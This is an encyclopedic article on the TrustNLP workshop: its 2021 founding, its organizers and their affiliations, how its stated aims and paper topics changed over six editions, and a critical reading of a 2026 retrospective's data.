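# The TrustNLP workshop: founding, organizing committee and institutional backers

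## How the workshop began in 2021

The Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP) is a research meeting that has taken place every year since 2021. Natural language processing (NLP) is the study and building of computer systems that handle human language, such as voice assistants, translation software and the large language models behind chatbots. TrustNLP papers are about problems with these systems. A model may treat one group of people worse than another, leak private data, fail when attacked or produce false statements, and often nobody can explain why it gave a particular answer.

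Each edition has run alongside a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in the field, or of its chapter for the Americas (NAACL). The conferences go by the same abbreviations. TrustNLP is much smaller than its hosts. The main volume of the *2021 Annual Conference of the North American Chapter* alone has 478 papers in the ACL Anthology, the association's online archive. In their retrospective *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) counted 144 papers in the workshop's proceedings over six editions, including eight from 2021 and 41 from 2026. Twelve of the thirteen people who wrote the retrospective have organized the workshop.

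### How a co-located workshop works

A big computational linguistics conference lasts most of a week, with a day or two for workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single subject. Groups of researchers, rather than the conference organizers, propose the workshops and run the ones that are selected.

For 2021, ACL selected workshops for four conferences through a single competition. Its *First Joint Call for Workshop Proposals* set a deadline of 6 October 2020. Its *SECOND JOINT CALL for Workshop Proposals* moved the deadline to 8 October, with decisions due on 8 November. A proposal could have up to two pages on the workshop and two on the people running it. The first two covered the topic, likely attendance, invited speakers and who would pay for them, the team's efforts to make its organizers and speakers diverse, and plans in case Covid-19 forced everything online. The other two covered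 the organizers, their experience of running such events, and the reviewers, including which ones had already agreed to serve.

The conferences' workshop co-chairs ran the process. For NAACL these were Bhavana Dalvi of the Allen Institute for AI, Michel Galley of Microsoft Research and Mamoru Komachi of Tokyo Metropolitan University. The criteria were originality, impact and the quality of the organizers and reviewers. ACL also planned to ask attendees of its recent events which workshops they would like to go to, and each team had to supply a tagline of up to 140 characters for the survey. The co-chairs then divided the workshops among the four conferences, considering the teams' preferences but not promising to follow them.

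A workshop gets a place in the conference schedule and a volume in the proceedings, but almost no money. ACL offered one free registration for an invited speaker and left every other cost to the organizers, which is one reason workshops seek sponsors. The organizers also had to publicize the event, handle the reviewing, prepare the proceedings and run the day. If they delivered the volume late, ACL would leave it out of the unified proceedings and the author indexes.

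The association wanted three reviews for every paper and no more than three papers per reviewer. TrustNLP has always used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. It has also always had two tracks, according to Gupta and colleagues. Archival papers appear in the proceedings and count as published. Non-archival papers get the same slot at the workshop but stay out of the proceedings, so their authors can publish them elsewhere. The non-archival track exists because ACL bars workshops from publishing work that has appeared, or will appear, in another venue.

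The system has changed only a little since then. NAACL's *Workshop Proposals*, the current call, has a committee of workshop chairs and ACL workshop officers judge the proposals for 2027. The committee may merge workshops that look too similar, and ACL can ban organizers who badly neglect their duties from proposing again for a year. The call does not mention an attendee survey. TrustNLP has added a fast track for papers that already have reviews from another ACL venue. The website of the 2025 edition, TrustNLP's *Fifth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing*, required an average rating above 2.5, and the 2026 call for papers from ACL required one above 2.75.

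### The first edition

TrustNLP's proposal would have been submitted under the 2020 call. The workshop next appears in a call for papers that Jwala Dhamala, one of the organizers, sent to five mailing lists and groups on 14 March 2021 (Dhamala, 2021, *CFP*). The proceedings list her affiliation as Alexa AI, the Amazon group behind the Alexa voice assistant, though she posted from an account labeled "RIT Student".

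Dhamala gave the submission date as 15 March, the day after her message, but further down she wrote "Deadline extended!" and linked to the workshop's website for the new dates. NAACL had suggested that workshops send their first call for papers on 6 December 2020 and their second on 1 March, so her message was probably a late reminder rather than the first announcement of TrustNLP. She gave no reason for the extension. Workshops often extend deadlines, so this is weak evidence that submissions were short.

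Apart from the extension, the dates closely followed NAACL's template. Decisions were due on 15 April and final versions on 26 April, four days earlier than NAACL required, and the workshop was set for 10 June. The organizers asked for papers of eight pages, or four for short papers, plus a statement on broader impact and ethical concerns. Authors could choose the non-archival track when they submitted or after seeing their reviews.

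NAACL 2021 was planned for Mexico City when the teams wrote their proposals, but the whole conference met online from 6 to 11 June. TrustNLP took place on 10 June.

The first proceedings volume, ACL's *TrustNLP* (2021), lists seven organizers. Four worked at Amazon's Alexa AI: Yada Pruksachatkun, Anil Ramakrishna, Satyapriya Krishna and Dhamala. The other three were academics: Kai-Wei Chang of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Tanaya Guha of the University of Warwick and Xiang Ren of the University of Southern California. Chang was also an Amazon Visiting Academic, a university researcher who holds a position at the company.

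Sixteen of the 22 reviewers listed only a university as their affiliation, including three from UCLA and two each from New York University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two reviewers came from Alexa AI. The other four worked at Disney Research, the software company Galois, the National Research Council of Canada, and Google DeepMind (jointly with University College London). The organizers didn't report how many submissions they received. If they followed ACL's guidance of three reviews per paper and three papers per reviewer, this group could have handled at most 22.

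The programme ran from 9:00 a.m. to 5:15 p.m. Richard Zemel, who held a research chair in machine learning at the University of Toronto, gave the opening keynote. Mandy Korpusik, an assistant professor at Loyola Marymount University, spoke after lunch. Robert Munro, author of *Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, gave the last keynote and appears in the list of speakers as Robert Monarch. Two hour-long blocks of talks with four papers each, a poster session, and an hour-long mentorship meeting that began during the lunch break took place between the keynotes. The programme has no details of the mentorship meeting, but the idea may have come from ACL's call for proposals, which named mentoring as one way to bring in a wider range of participants.

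The eight printed papers covered a narrower range than the workshop does today. Gupta and colleagues later classed five of them under explainability, two under fairness and one under privacy. Zheng Tang and Mihai Surdeanu, for instance, trained a system that finds relations between things mentioned in a text and gives a readable reason for each finding. Abigail Matthews and seven co-authors looked for gender bias in Wikipedia text in nine languages, including Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, and found that measures designed for English need careful adapting to work in other languages. Hossein Azarpanah and Mohsen Farhadloo studied bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a model, and found that the amount they measured depended a good deal on which similarity measure and summary statistic they used. Oluwaseyi Feyisetan and Shiva Kasiviswanathan wrote the only privacy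 paper, on releasing such embeddings without revealing private information. None of the papers covered truthfulness, now the workshop's most common subject, or attacks against models.

### Who founded it

Nobody involved seems to have recorded whose idea TrustNLP was. The prefaces, calls for papers and organizers' biographies don't name an originator. Neither does the account of the series in the 2026 retrospective, which Pruksachatkun, Ramakrishna, Dhamala and Chang helped write, although all four were there at the start.

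The documents point most towards Yada Pruksachatkun as the founder, but the evidence is thin. Her name comes first in the 2021 committee list and again in ACL's *TrustNLP 2022* (2022), by which time she had left Amazon. Neither list is alphabetical, so the order probably means something. But committees put a name first for many reasons, and the Anthology's record of the 2022 volume, ACL's *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP 2022)* (2022), lists another organizer, Apurv Verma, as first editor.

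Rahul Gupta, who manages responsible-AI research at Amazon, was one of the 22 reviewers for the first edition, but not an organizer. He reviewed again in 2022 and joined the organizers in 2023. On his web page, he writes that he leads the TrustNLP series. IAPP's *Rahul Gupta*, an undated biography from an association of privacy professionals, credits him with co-organizing the last three editions, which would fit 2023 to 2025.

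Gupta says he leads the workshop series now, but he does not claim to have started it. The evidence that he helped start it is suggestive at best. He worked at Alexa AI at the same time as four of the organizers, and he is listed first among the reviewers in both 2021 and 2022, in lists that are not alphabetical.

The October 2020 proposal would be the document to check, because ACL required it to name every organizer and describe their experience, but it might only list the same seven names. Unless one of the seven says otherwise, it is safest to say that they founded the workshop together, with Pruksachatkun most likely in the lead.

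### The six editions

The workshop published eight papers in each of its first two years and 28 in 2023, its first edition after the release of ChatGPT.

In the prefaces to the proceedings, the organizers reported 57 submissions and 41 acceptances for 2023 (ACL, *TrustNLP 2023*, 2023), 44 and 40 for 2024 (ACL, 2024), and 66 and 45 for 2025 (ACL, *TrustNLP 2025*, 2025), for acceptance rates of 72%, 91% and 68%. The high 2024 rate may partly reflect the non-archival track, since 19 of that year's 40 accepted papers stayed out of the proceedings. That track is open to papers that other venues have already accepted, which reviewers have little reason to reject. The rates are therefore a weaker measure of reviewing standards than they would be for a conference. The 2022 volume has no preface and so no such figures.

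The counts of archival papers disagree in three places, each time by one:

- **2021.** In the preface the organizers wrote that they had accepted 11 papers, two of them non-archival. That should leave nine, but the volume contains eight. Authors could switch to the non-archival track after seeing their reviews, so one of them may have done so late. This is a guess.
- **2022.** The contents page has nine papers and the Anthology's record has eight. The missing one is "ER-TEST", a study of methods for training models with the help of explanations. One of its authors was Xiang Ren, an organizer the year before.
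- **2025.** The organizers put the number at 37 in the preface, while the contents pages of the same volume list 38.

The Anthology's page for the *Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP)* supports the lower figure for 2022, eight papers, and the higher one for 2025, 38, after subtracting the front matter it counts as an item in each volume. The retrospective's total of 144 also adds up only with these figures and eight papers in 2021. The table below uses those numbers.

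Dates and venues are easier to confirm. NAACL's *Workshops* page for 2022 lists TrustNLP on 14 July, the same date as the proceedings. In *Proceedings of the 4th Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP 2024)*, Chang, Ovalle and colleagues (2024) announced a hybrid meeting, as the organizers had in 2023. The 2024 meeting was in Mexico City, where the pandemic had prevented the workshop from meeting three years earlier. In ACL's 2026 conference programme, TrustNLP had half a day, on a Saturday morning. The first edition had eight published papers and lasted a full day, and the sixth had 41 papers. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

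| Year | Date | Host conference | Place | Submissions | Accepted | Archival papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 June | NAACL | Online | – | 11 | 8 |
| 2022 | 14 July | NAACL | Seattle | – | – | 8 |
| 2023 | 14 July | ACL | Toronto and online | 57 | 41 | 28 |
| 2024 | 21 June | NAACL | Mexico City and online | 44 | 40 | 21 |
| 2025 | 3 May | NAACL | Albuquerque | 66 | 45 | 38 |
| 2026 | 4 July | ACL | San Diego | – | – | 41 |

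## What the organizers said the workshop was for

The founders explained why they started TrustNLP in a short preface to the proceedings of its first edition, *First Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2021). They began by describing NLP's spread into everyday products, such as virtual assistants, recommendation systems and tools for managing personal healthcare. Researchers had made this progress mostly by improving accuracy, meaning how often a model gives the right answer, but had more recently begun to add other requirements, especially that models be fair and protect privacy.

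The founders complained that researchers seldom considered these requirements together, although some critical questions involve two of them at once. They wanted the workshop to bring the separate subjects together.

### The conflict between fairness and privacy

As their one example, the founders wrote that fairness and privacy are hard to satisfy at the same time because fairness requires knowing which demographic groups a user belongs to. They didn't elaborate, but a voice assistant illustrates the problem well.

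Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant understands two groups of speakers equally well. Group A makes 90% of the requests and group B makes 10%. The assistant fails on 5% of A's requests and 25% of B's, so it fails on 7% of requests overall (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25%). But an assistant that failed on 7% of requests from each group would have the same overall rate. Unless the company knows who belongs to which group, it can't tell a fair assistant from one that fails group B five times as often.

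A company that cares about privacy tries not to hold that information. Ethnicity and disability are sensitive, and a database that links them to voice recordings could leak. The simplest protection is never to ask, but that makes the comparison impossible. A less restrictive one is differential privacy, the first topic listed for the 2021 workshop. It adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. But the same amount of noise distorts the count for a small group more than for a large one, and fairness checks are often about small groups.

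The founders called this problem a "tension". The company could partly resolve it by paying volunteers to state their group and record test requests, without involving its other customers. But the volunteers might not talk like the customers, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever the assistant changed.

### Where the list of aims came from

The founders asked for papers on models that are "explainable, fair, privacy-preserving, causal, and robust". People can find reasons for an explainable model's answers. A causal model relies on causes rather than correlations in the data, and a robust model keeps working when the input is unusual or designed to trick it. The organizers credited the phrase to the Trustworthy ML (machine learning) Initiative in both the preface and the call for papers that Dhamala sent out in March 2021.

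This was a project to help people get into research on trustworthy machine learning. Nine people signed the email announcing the Trustworthy ML Initiative, as its "organizers and advisors", without saying who was which:

- Hima Lakkaraju of Harvard
- Sara Hooker of Google Brain
- Sarah Tan of Facebook
- Subho Majumdar of AT&T Labs Research
- Chhavi Yadav and Kamalika Chaudhuri of the University of California, San Diego
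- Jaydeep Borkar of Pune University
- Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University
- Kush Varshney of IBM Research

They wrote that they had recently launched the project and that the first seminar would be on 29 October. The year must be 2020, because the notice for *In ML we trust*, the Trustworthy ML Initiative's social event at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2020, also describes the project as newly launched.

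In the announcement, the nine said that researchers increasingly wanted models that were accurate and also had the five qualities in the phrase. They worried that newcomers had no guide to the large body of earlier work, and that few people noticed early-career researchers' work. So they ran an online seminar every two weeks, gave students short slots to present their work, and collected links to courses and textbooks. For the first anniversary, the Trustworthy ML Initiative held an online event with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, where one discussion group considered whether unfairness is a security risk.

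TrustNLP's founders borrowed the list of five qualities but not the complaint that people studied them separately. The nine signatories treated the qualities as parts of one field and wanted to make that field easier to enter.

There is also no sign that they helped found the workshop. None of them was among its organizers or reviewers in 2021. TrustNLP's *The 2nd Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2022) lists Majumdar as an invited speaker, and he and Yadav reviewed papers for later editions. Workshop proposals were due on 8 October 2020, probably a week or two before the announcement, so the founders may have adopted the phrase only after proposing the workshop.

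### How the stated aims changed

After an edition without a preface, the organizers repeated the founding argument in TrustNLP's *The Third Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2023), adding ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E to the voice assistants as product examples. They now called considering each objective separately "a major limitation". They kept the fairness and privacy example and described the goal as a more comprehensive notion of trustworthy NLP.

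*The Fourth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2024) makes the same argument, this time citing video generators and a medical language model from Google. The organizers described research on the different objectives as "siloed" and again used fairness and privacy as their example.

In 2025 the organizers changed their case for the workshop. The preface to TrustNLP's *The 5th Workshop on Trustworthy NLP* (2025) has more about risks from large language models, including privacy breaches, bias, copyright violation and deliberate manipulation. In 2021 the organizers had justified the workshop by a gap in the research. Now they also cited demand from outside the field, writing that the public, policymakers and organizations wanted assurances about these systems. They still hoped to "bridge the gaps" between the objectives, but they dropped the example and no longer explained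 why the objectives might conflict.

The 2026 call for papers from ACL is mostly about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as coding or web research for a user. The organizers reused the phrase from 2021, this time without crediting the Trustworthy ML Initiative. They did not mention researchers working separately or conflicting aims. The omission may not mean much, since Dhamala's 2021 call didn't mention them either, and a call for papers is usually more practical than a preface.

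The organizers listed eight topics in 2021, 11 in 2025 and 13 in 2026. The 2023 and 2024 prefaces have no such list. The table groups similar wordings together.

| Topic | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explainability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secure and trustworthy generation of data or text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Industry applications | Yes | Yes | Yes |
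| Accountability | Yes | – | Yes |
| Ethics | Yes | – | Yes |
| Causal inference | Yes | – | Yes |
| Robustness | – | Yes | Yes |
| Red-teaming, attacks and defenses | – | Yes | Yes |
| Hallucination | – | Yes | Yes |
| Toxic language | – | Yes | Yes |
| Culturally aware models | – | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment and human preferences | – | Yes | – |
| Unlearning and model editing | – | – | Yes |
| Dual use | – | – | Yes |

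Most of the new topics come from problems with large language models. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Hallucination means producing fluent but false statements, and unlearning means trying to remove the effect of particular data from a model after training. Robustness was missing from the 2021 list but was already in the phrase above it.

The organizers did not list conflicts between the aims as a topic in any of the three years. On the 2025 TrustNLP website and in the 2026 call, they welcomed work that draws on other disciplines, but this is different from asking for work that combines the aims. They especially wanted papers on fairness and privacy together, but did not mention this in the 2021 email.

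### Whether the papers joined the subjects

The best evidence of the workshop's stated purpose comes from the 2026 retrospective, although Gupta and colleagues were studying how the workshop's subjects had changed over time. To do this, they sorted all 144 archival papers into six "trust dimensions".

They took most of the six categories from TrustLLM and DecodingTrust, two published sets of tests for language models. They merged safety with machine ethics, put toxic language under fairness, and added explainability, which neither set measures but which dominated the workshop's first two editions. None of the six covers causality, one of the founders' five qualities.

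One author read only the title and abstract of each paper and marked every dimension that was a primary focus. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0, did the same with the same instructions. All three annotators agreed completely on 87 papers (60%), and at least one model matched the author on 112 (78%). The author then reviewed the 57 disputed papers alongside the models' suggestions and made the final decisions.

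The authors report that Sonnet agreed with the human on 92.2% of the individual yes-or-no decisions and Nova on 90.5%. These rates are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered no would match about 82% of the final labels.

Cohen's kappa is a better measure because it corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Overall, Sonnet scored 0.79 and Nova 0.72. Both models did well on fairness and privacy, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.89. They did worst on ethics and safety, at 0.53 and 0.51, and truthfulness was also difficult, at 0.65 and 0.67.

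The columns from fairness to explainability are the retrospective's counts. The last column comes from the human annotator's labels in its appendix.

| Year | Fairness and bias | Robustness and attacks | Privacy | Ethics and safety | Truthfulness | Explainability | All labels | Archival papers | Papers with two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
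| 2022 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 29 | 28 | 2 |
| 2024 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 22 | 21 | 4 |
| 2025 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 35 | 38 | 1 |
| 2026 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 13 | 13 | 50 | 41 | 11 |
| Total | 30 | 27 | 9 | 20 | 38 | 29 | 153 | 144 | 20 |

The retrospective's text doesn't always match its table. For 2026, the text gives 11 explainability papers and eight on ethics and safety, but the table lists 13 and nine. The abstract gives truthfulness as 37% of the papers from 2025 and 2026, but 27 out of 79 is 34%. Perhaps the authors wrote some passages before settling the labels.

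Gupta and colleagues connect the wide range of subjects in 2023 with the release of ChatGPT. That is plausible, but the workshop also grew sharply that year. An edition with only eight papers is unlikely to cover six subjects, so some of the range probably came just from having more papers.

Few of the 144 papers covered two subjects. The human annotator gave 113 papers one label, 20 papers (about 14%) two, and 11 papers none, for a total of 153 labels. The most common pair was truthfulness and explainability, with five papers.

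**No paper covered both fairness and privacy**, the combination the organizers used as their example in three prefaces. Only two papers combined privacy with another topic, which was robustness in both cases, and both were about getting private data out of a model.

None of the nine papers mainly about privacy was also about fairness, but if the subjects had combined at random, only about two would have been, so the lack of overlap is less significant than it seems. Overlap between subjects also seems to be growing. Eleven of the 41 papers in 2026 had two labels, compared with nine of the 103 earlier papers.

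The method also misses some papers that combine subjects, because the annotators marked only each paper's primary focus. For example, a 2023 audit by Kyra Yee and colleagues, whose abstract is on ACL's conference website, found that a model Twitter used to limit the reach of mildly abusive posts penalized marginalized groups too heavily, for instance when they reclaimed insults. The audit used neither demographic labels nor software that guesses a writer's dialect. It partly answers the founders' problem, because it checks for unfairness without finding out who anyone is, but all three annotators labeled it as fairness only.

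Sonnet and Nova each gave two labels to more than 30 papers, more than the human did, but neither marked any paper for both fairness and privacy. The retrospective leaves out non-archival papers. Including them might have changed the results a little, since the 2023 edition had at least two on privacy.

### Trade-offs without a common framework

The workshop published research on conflicts between aims, mostly between fairness and an aim other than privacy. In 2022 two papers dealt with fairness and explainability together. In 2024 Stephanie Brandl, Emanuele Bugliarello and Ilias Chalkidis found that methods which improved one did not reliably improve the other. This matters because people often hope explanations will help them find and remove bias.

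The same year, Minh Duc Bui and Katharina von der Wense studied adapters, small add-on modules that developers train instead of retraining a whole model. The adapters saved training time and were nearly as accurate as full retraining. Their effect on fairness varied by group, and in some settings they made existing bias worse.

Gupta and colleagues say the "defining contribution" of 2024 was recognizing that dimensions of trust conflict with one another. The founders had published the same idea three years earlier, so only the evidence was new. None of the 21 archival papers in 2024 was mainly about privacy.

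The authors also conclude that, after six editions, TrustNLP still has no theoretical framework that connects fairness, robustness, factuality, privacy and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). TrustLLM and DecodingTrust list such qualities but do not work out how they affect one another. The authors argue that a framework would have to cover the trade-offs, allow for different ways of using a model, and draw on evidence from inside models as well as from their answers. Without one, they expect each new AI capability to start another separate line of research.

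Most of the authors have organized the workshop and had little reason to play down its achievements, which makes their conclusion more believable. Their test is also stricter than the one the founders set, because the founders promised to bring researchers together, not to produce a theory.

Their more flattering claim, that TrustNLP is representative of the wider field, calls for more caution. To test it, they collected papers from the 2021 to 2026 main programmes of four larger conferences: ACL, NAACL, EACL (the European chapter's conference) and EMNLP (a conference on empirical methods). They kept the 2,169 papers whose titles contained at least one of 30 trust-related words, such as "fairness", "jailbreak" or "hallucination". Sonnet sorted these into the six dimensions, and they used its labels for the TrustNLP papers too, to keep the comparison even.

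The workshop's mix of subjects was close to the average of the four conferences. The paper shows this in a chart and reports no statistical test. The choice of title words also affects the result, since a longer list of words about fairness would have brought in more fairness papers. According to the paper, the findings may not apply to machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, or to FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability.

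Even if the match is real, it doesn't support the founders' case much. They thought the field was neglecting the connections between subjects, and a workshop with the same mix of subjects could be neglecting them just as badly. A useful comparison would be with how often papers at the larger conferences join two subjects. Sonnet's labels for the 2,169 papers would give that figure, but it is unpublished, so it is hard to know whether 14% is high or low.

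## Who has run the workshop, year by year

Nineteen people have organized at least one edition of TrustNLP. Only Kai-Wei Chang and Jwala Dhamala have organized all six.

The table gives each organizer's affiliation as printed that year. The entries for 2021 to 2025 come from the front matter of the proceedings, including ACL's *TrustNLP 2024* (2024), and those for 2026 from the call for papers. A dash means the person did not organize that edition, and "none" means they did but the volume lists no affiliation for them. USC is the University of Southern California, UT Austin is the University of Texas at Austin, and "visiting" is short for Amazon Visiting Academic. AGI and Nova RAI are Amazon groups.

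| Organizer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai-Wei Chang | UCLA, visiting | UCLA | UCLA, Alexa AI | UCLA, visiting | UCLA, Amazon | UCLA, Nova RAI |
| Jwala Dhamala | Alexa AI | Amazon Alexa | Alexa AI | Amazon AGI | Alexa AI | Nova RAI |
| Yang Trista Cao | – | Maryland | Maryland | Maryland | UT Austin | Nova RAI |
| Aram Galstyan | – | USC | USC, Alexa AI | USC, visiting | USC, Amazon Alexa | USC, Amazon AGI |
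| Rahul Gupta | – | – | Alexa AI | Amazon AGI | none | Nova RAI |
| Anoop Kumar | – | – | Alexa AI | Amazon AGI | Amazon | Capital One |
| Ninareh Mehrabi | – | – | Alexa AI | Amazon AGI | Amazon | Meta |
| Yada Pruksachatkun | Alexa AI | Infinitus | Infinitus | – | – | – |
| Anil Ramakrishna | Alexa AI | – | – | – | Amazon | Meta |
| Satyapriya Krishna | Alexa AI | – | – | – | none | Nova RAI |
| Apurv Verma | – | Amazon Alexa | Alexa AI | – | – | – |
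| Anaelia Ovalle | – | – | UCLA | UCLA | – | – |
| Anubrata Das | – | – | – | – | UT Austin | UT Austin |
| Tharindu Kumarage | – | – | – | – | none | Nova RAI |
| Yixin Wan | – | – | – | – | UCLA | UCLA |
| Tanaya Guha | Warwick | – | – | – | – | – |
| Xiang Ren | USC | – | – | – | – | – |
| Jieyu Zhao | – | – | – | USC | – | – |
| Christos Christodoulopoulos | – | – | – | – | – | Information Commissioner's Office |

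The 2026 call went out at least four months before the workshop, so the committee could have changed afterwards. ACL's conference programme lists only Chang as an organizer that year, while every other workshop on the page has at least two. Chang was also the contact person in the ACL call, so he may have entered only his own name when he registered the workshop.

### Problems with the printed affiliations

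The affiliations listed in the proceedings can be incomplete. The 2022 proceedings list Chang and Galstyan only under their universities, but *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) also lists both under Amazon's Alexa AI. So if the proceedings list no Amazon affiliation for someone, that is only weak evidence that they had no position there.

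The listed affiliations can also be out of date. Dhamala's entry goes from Amazon AGI in 2024 back to Alexa AI in 2025, which is more likely an old label than a return to an old job. In the same 2025 list from ACL, Galstyan's entry repeats "University of Southern California" three times, seemingly because software copied stored profiles, which people often forget to update. Das appears under UT Austin in the 2026 call but under Autodesk, the design-software company, in the retrospective that August. The table can date a job change only to within a year or so.

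Some organizers' names vary between volumes. The Anthology's author page *Trista Cao* covers only the 2023 and 2025 volumes, because the other two she edited carry her full name, Yang Trista Cao. The 2023 and 2025 volumes also misspell Galstyan as "Galystan". A count by exact spelling would include each of these two people twice.

### How stable the committee has been

Four of the eight departures came after the first edition, when Ramakrishna, Krishna, Guha and Ren left. No reasons appear in the proceedings. Ramakrishna and Krishna came back in 2025.

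| Edition | Organizers | Stayed from the year before | New | Returning | Left since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | – | 7 | – | – |
| 2022 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2025 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2026 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In their retrospective, Gupta and colleagues write twice that TrustNLP has a "stable core", once of institutions and once of organizers. The claim about institutions holds up well, since Amazon, UCLA and USC have each had someone on every committee. However, Chang was UCLA's only organizer in the first two years, and USC's place passed from Ren to Galstyan.

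The claim about organizers is true from 2023 onwards. Chang, Dhamala, Cao, Galstyan, Gupta, Kumar and Mehrabi have organized all four editions in that period and made up more than half of the committee each time. The claim is overstated for the series as a whole, since fewer than half of the founders stayed on for the second year.

The retrospective gives the stable core of organizers as one reason TrustNLP is a good place to trace how research on trust has changed. The reasoning is presumably that if the same people run a workshop every year, changes in its papers come from the field rather than from the organizers' tastes. But the committee grew from six to ten in 2023, just as the papers spread to many more subjects, so the new organizers may have contributed to that change.

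I don't think this would be a strong objection, though.

All six organizers from 2022 stayed on in 2023, and new members joined them. The committee had lost the most organizers a year earlier, but that changed little, since explainability was the most common subject before and after. The organizers also have limited influence over what the workshop publishes because they accept more than two-thirds of submissions.

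### Who led each edition

None of the volumes lists one person as being in charge. The best clue is the editor order, because computer scientists often put the person who did the most work first and the most senior person last. The first editor was Pruksachatkun in 2021, Verma in 2022, Ovalle in 2023 and 2024, and Cao in 2025.

Gupta is listed last among the organizers in 2023 and 2024, and second to last, just before Chang, in 2025. This fits Gupta's statement on his web page that he leads the series. But the order is only a rough guide, because the organizer list in ACL's 2023 front matter starts with Mehrabi, not Ovalle, and the 2025 list is mostly alphabetical.

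### How people joined

Twelve of the 19 organizers joined after the first edition. Four of them had reviewed papers for the workshop first:

- Gupta reviewed in 2021 and 2022 and became an organizer in 2023.
- Mehrabi reviewed in 2022, from USC, and became an organizer in 2023.
- Zhao reviewed in 2021 and 2022, from UCLA, and became an organizer in 2024, after moving to USC. Zhao also gave a keynote that year.
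- Wan reviewed in 2024 and became an organizer in 2025.

Krishna also reviewed in 2024, while at Harvard, before returning to the committee. The other eight newcomers are not in any earlier reviewer list, so reviewing may help someone join the committee but is not required.

Knowing the organizers may matter more. Cao and Galstyan joined in 2022, the year they published the fairness paper with Pruksachatkun, Chang, Gupta and Dhamala. Das joined in 2025, when both Das and Cao were at UT Austin. The application process may encourage teams to pick people whose work they know, because in its call for 2026 workshops ACL asked for two to five sentences on each organizer's interests, expertise and experience of running events.

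Some of the organizers may have been other organizers' doctoral students. Ovalle and Wan were at UCLA with Chang, and Zhao had also been there while reviewing. Mehrabi was at USC with Galstyan, and they had a paper together in the 2022 workshop. But the proceedings don't record who supervised whom, and people at the same university write papers together for many other reasons.

Two organizers moved from universities to Amazon. Mehrabi was listed at USC in the 2022 proceedings and joined the committee a year later while at Alexa AI. Cao organized four editions while at universities and was listed at Amazon in 2026. Krishna moved from Alexa AI to Harvard and then back to Amazon. There is no evidence that the workshop led to any of these jobs, and Cao was already writing papers with Amazon researchers by the time she first organized it.

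### Where the organizers went

Five organizers have left Amazon and, as far as the printed affiliations show, have not returned. Pruksachatkun was the first to leave. By July 2022 she was at Infinitus Systems, which automates healthcare phone calls, and by August 2026 she was at Salesforce, which sells business software. She may have left Amazon before March 2022, because the fairness paper lists a personal email address for her but Amazon addresses for her Amazon co-authors. Verma, who last organized in 2023, was at the New Jersey Institute of Technology by August 2026.

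The other three, Kumar, Mehrabi and Ramakrishna, were all at Amazon in the May 2025 proceedings. In the call for the 2026 workshop, Kumar was at the bank Capital One and the other two were at Meta. All three stayed on the committee, so organizers evidently don't need to work at Amazon to remain on it.

Ovalle, previously at UCLA, also joined Meta, but after leaving the committee. Christodoulopoulos, the only newcomer in 2026, works at the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. No other organizer has listed a government body as an affiliation.

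### The research they did together

Several founders were already working together on fairness when the workshop began. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset for measuring bias in text written by language models. Its seven authors include four of the workshop's seven founding organizers (Dhamala, Krishna, Pruksachatkun and Chang), as well as Gupta. They presented it at the FAccT conference in March 2021, the same month Dhamala sent out the workshop's call for papers.

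To use BOLD, a researcher gives a model the beginnings of sentences about different groups of people, lets it write the rest, and compares the results. The prompts cover profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. A later survey, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), notes in BOLD's favor that its creators checked many of the metrics against human judgments. But the dataset is only in English and relies heavily on Wikipedia, which has its own biases. If Wikipedia describes two groups differently, the prompts will differ too, and some of the apparent bias in a model's answers may come from the prompts.

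All six organizers described below wrote the 2022 fairness paper with Varun Kumar of Amazon, who reviewed for the workshop that year and is not the organizer Anoop Kumar. Cao and colleagues compared two ways of measuring bias. Intrinsic metrics measure bias within a language model, such as whether it represents "nurse" as closer to "woman" than to "man". Extrinsic metrics measure bias in a finished application, such as whether a filter for abusive posts makes more mistakes with posts about one group than another.

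In tests on 19 models, intrinsic and extrinsic fairness metrics did not necessarily correlate, even after corrections for mismatches between the metrics, noise in the test data and differences in experimental setup. A model can therefore look fair by one measure and unfair by the other, so developers can't rely on checking a model once with an intrinsic metric instead of testing every application built on it.

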